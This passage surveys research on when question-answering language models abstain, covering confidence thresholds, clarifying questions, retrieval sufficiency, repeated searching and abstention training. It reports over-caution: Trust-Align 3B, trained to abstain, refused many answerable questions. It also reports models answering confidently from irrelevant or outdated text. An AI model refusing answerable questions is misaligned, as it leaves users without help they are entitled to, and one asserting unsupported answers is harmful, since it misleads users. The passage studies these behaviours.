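If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. If wrong answers have no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

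*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting this rule in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. Models would be told to answer only if they are more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.)

F1 implies a much lower threshold. By the F1 formula, one more answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1. For ETC's long answers, with an F1 of 75.8, the threshold is about 38%. A system tuned for F1 will therefore give many answers that someone who needs 75% confidence would not want.

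The rule also needs a good estimate of $p$, which is hard to get for unfamiliar questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to judge whether answers from the language model Qwen3-14B were correct. The model had no search tool, and the thresholds were 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector, compared with 20.2% using its own calibrated confidence. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

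The selector was trained only on TriviaQA. On the open-domain version of Natural Questions, it still did better than using the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, but it scored worse than always abstaining would have. Strict grading may explain part of the low score, because it can reject valid answers missing from the reference list. Still, a selector that works well on one set of questions can be too confident on another.

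### Different causes need different responses

When confidence is too low, a system can do other things besides abstain. Asai and Choi mention that predicting answerability is useful when errors are expensive and abstaining is cheaper, but they don't set out a policy for deployed systems. Applying their advice on datasets and models to a live system gives something like this:

| Cause | Response | Basis |
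|---|---|---|
| Factoid miss | Search other pages, tables and websites | Extends Asai and Choi's advice on datasets |
| Non-factoid or multi-evidence question | Combine sources and write an answer | Asai and Choi's advice on models |
| Ill-defined question | Ask what the person meant | Extends Asai and Choi's advice to annotators |
| False premise | Point out the doubtful assumption | Kim and colleagues' proposal |
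| Overlooked answer | Give the answer | Inference |
| No source after a reasonable search | Abstain and explain what is missing | Inference |

A model doesn't know in advance why a question will go unanswered, but it can detect some causes earlier than others. The low error rates on ill-defined questions suggest that a model can often spot them before it searches. It can detect a retrieval miss only after reading the page and finding no answer. It would therefore make sense to check the question before searching and the evidence afterwards, though Asai and Choi did not test this.

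#### Asking what the person meant

Choi later studied clarifying questions with Michael Zhang in *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023). They used ambiguous queries from Natural Questions for which other researchers had written out the possible meanings. In about 48% of the ambiguous cases they analyzed, a word or name had several referents. For example, "friday night lights" in "Who wins at the end of friday night lights?" could refer to the film, the book or the television series. In another 44%, the question had several valid answers, as in "When did west germany win the world cup?"

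GPT-3's share of correct answers rose from 51.8% to 61.8% when it was given a clarifying question and the user's reply. The test was favorable because another model wrote both the question and the reply with access to the list of possible meanings. When every meaning counted equally, the gain was larger, from 22.7% to 40.8%. In practice, many people mean the most common reading, so asking every time would waste their effort.

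Zhang and Choi separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's lack of knowledge. A clarifying question helps when the user's intention is unclear, but only if the model would know the answer once the user had replied. Their method simulates several possible exchanges and measures how much the user's apparent intention varies across them. When the system could ask about only 10% of the inputs, choosing them this way improved performance twice as much as choosing them at random.

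#### Pointing out a doubtful premise

Kim and colleagues tested whether people prefer an explanation to a bare refusal. They chose 100 questions whose presuppositions could not be verified and had five raters compare four kinds of response in pairs. For "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel", one response just called the question unanswerable, while another added that the system could not verify that anyone sells the animal.

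Raters preferred the responses that named the presupposition to all three alternatives, most clearly to the bare refusal. One alternative gave a random sentence from a related article as the reason, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. However, the researchers had picked the questions and written the explanations by hand. Their best automatic method for checking presuppositions was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. The study shows that people like a correct explanation, but it didn't test how they would react to a system that often doubts true premises.

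### Does the retrieved text contain an answer?

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of documents fetched by a search. They face a version of the old answerability problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

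Unlike the rules of Natural Questions and TyDi QA, this definition lets a model combine facts from several passages. It also doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can judge whether the passages are sufficient without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 hand-labeled examples.

If a model abstained whenever the text was insufficient, it would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the text was insufficient. Sometimes the model could answer without the text, or needed it only for one missing link. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a lucky guess was likely.

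Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Compared with confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those the model gave by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain depended on the data, and the sufficiency judgment added nothing for Gemma on Musique, a set of questions that require several facts.

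They also found that models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decrease is desirable, since a model that has found an answer should give it. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

### When another search does harm

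Another search is worthwhile if it is likely to find the answer and unlikely to mislead the model. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining earns zero. Suppose also that the model would abstain without another search, that the search has a 40% chance of finding a page with the answer, and that the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has such a page. The searches that find one then add $0.4 \times (0.95 - 3 \times 0.05) = 0.32$ points to the average score across all such searches.

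The model should still abstain in the other 60% of cases. If a useless page leads it to a wrong answer with probability $m$, the expected loss is $0.6 \times 3m = 1.8m$. The search therefore helps only if $m$ is below about 18%. ETC answered 24% of the factoid questions whose page had no answering paragraph, so at that rate the extra search would do more harm than good.

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how repeated searching affected 27 language models. They wrote 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, and the unanswerable questions were about facts from pages created later. One of these was how much protection copper horse armor provides, but the copy described only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

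A correct response had to acknowledge that the information was missing. One model instead said that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and would provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues counted this as a failure, because an outdated wiki can't show that something doesn't exist now. The table gives averages over 40 combinations of model and thinking setting.

| | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
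|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Repeated searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first search helped on both kinds of question. With repeated searching, a model could request up to two more rounds if it judged the text insufficient. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered correct abstention by 10 points. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a Sulfur Cube after one search. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. ETC made much the same mistake with Billy Joel.

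Whether repeated searching is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Suppose the model loses one point for each unanswerable question it now answers instead of abstaining, and its errors on answerable questions don't increase. Repeated searching is then worthwhile only when fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. With a three-point penalty, the limit is below 3%.

The experiment doesn't show why abstention fell, because the extra rounds both gave models more text and added a prompt asking whether that text was enough to answer. The added text may be part of the reason, since retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced correct abstention. All the questions are about one game, so the result could differ in other subjects.

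#### Why studies disagree about retrieval

Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less with retrieval, while Thakur and colleagues found that they correctly abstain more often. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers and counted all abstentions, including those that retrieval ought to eliminate. Thakur and colleagues' abstention score covers only questions whose answers are missing from the wiki. In 33 of their 40 configurations, retrieval made models correctly abstain more often and attempt more of the answerable questions.

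*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the other two results. It also tested unanswerable questions, but found that search reduced correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7% on average, while raising accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. In the other eight models, average abstention fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%.

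The type of question probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Xie and colleagues used questions about the unknown future, questions with false premises, and underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" A model can often recognize these problems without searching, and a search may distract it with text that looks relevant. The Minecraft questions look ordinary, so a model may need to search to discover that the information is missing.

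Whether a model abstains also depends on what its search returns. When all the relevant evidence that Xie and colleagues' models retrieved pointed to a question being unanswerable, they abstained about 90% of the time or more. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they abstained less than 20% of the time. But only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable, probably because people rarely write pages to say that nobody knows something.

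Telling models in the prompt that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% on average across six models, and showing examples raised it to 63.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two percentage points.

### Can training solve the problem?

More capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that model size made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than their counterparts without it. Those models are now old, but among more recent ones, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and either size or release date.

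Training a model specifically to abstain can make it abstain on many answerable questions too. One such model in Thakur and colleagues' tests, Trust-Align 3B, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The training had made it more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

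Newer training methods have achieved better trade-offs, at least in small models. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model full reward for success, partial reward for abstaining and none for an error. With a partial reward of 0.8, the model gains from answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, which is equivalent to the threshold rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards could produce a model that always abstained, because the training signal faded as abstention approached 100%. Their method changes the objective to preserve this signal.

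On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a four-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, because most of the answers it withheld had been wrong. However, the model was learning the limits of its own ability, and a model that does this well may still rely on a misleading page.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to insufficient evidence. They trained four small models to stop reasoning soon after noticing that a question lacked necessary information. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks,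 so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The models had no search tool, so they never had to choose between abstaining and looking for the missing information.
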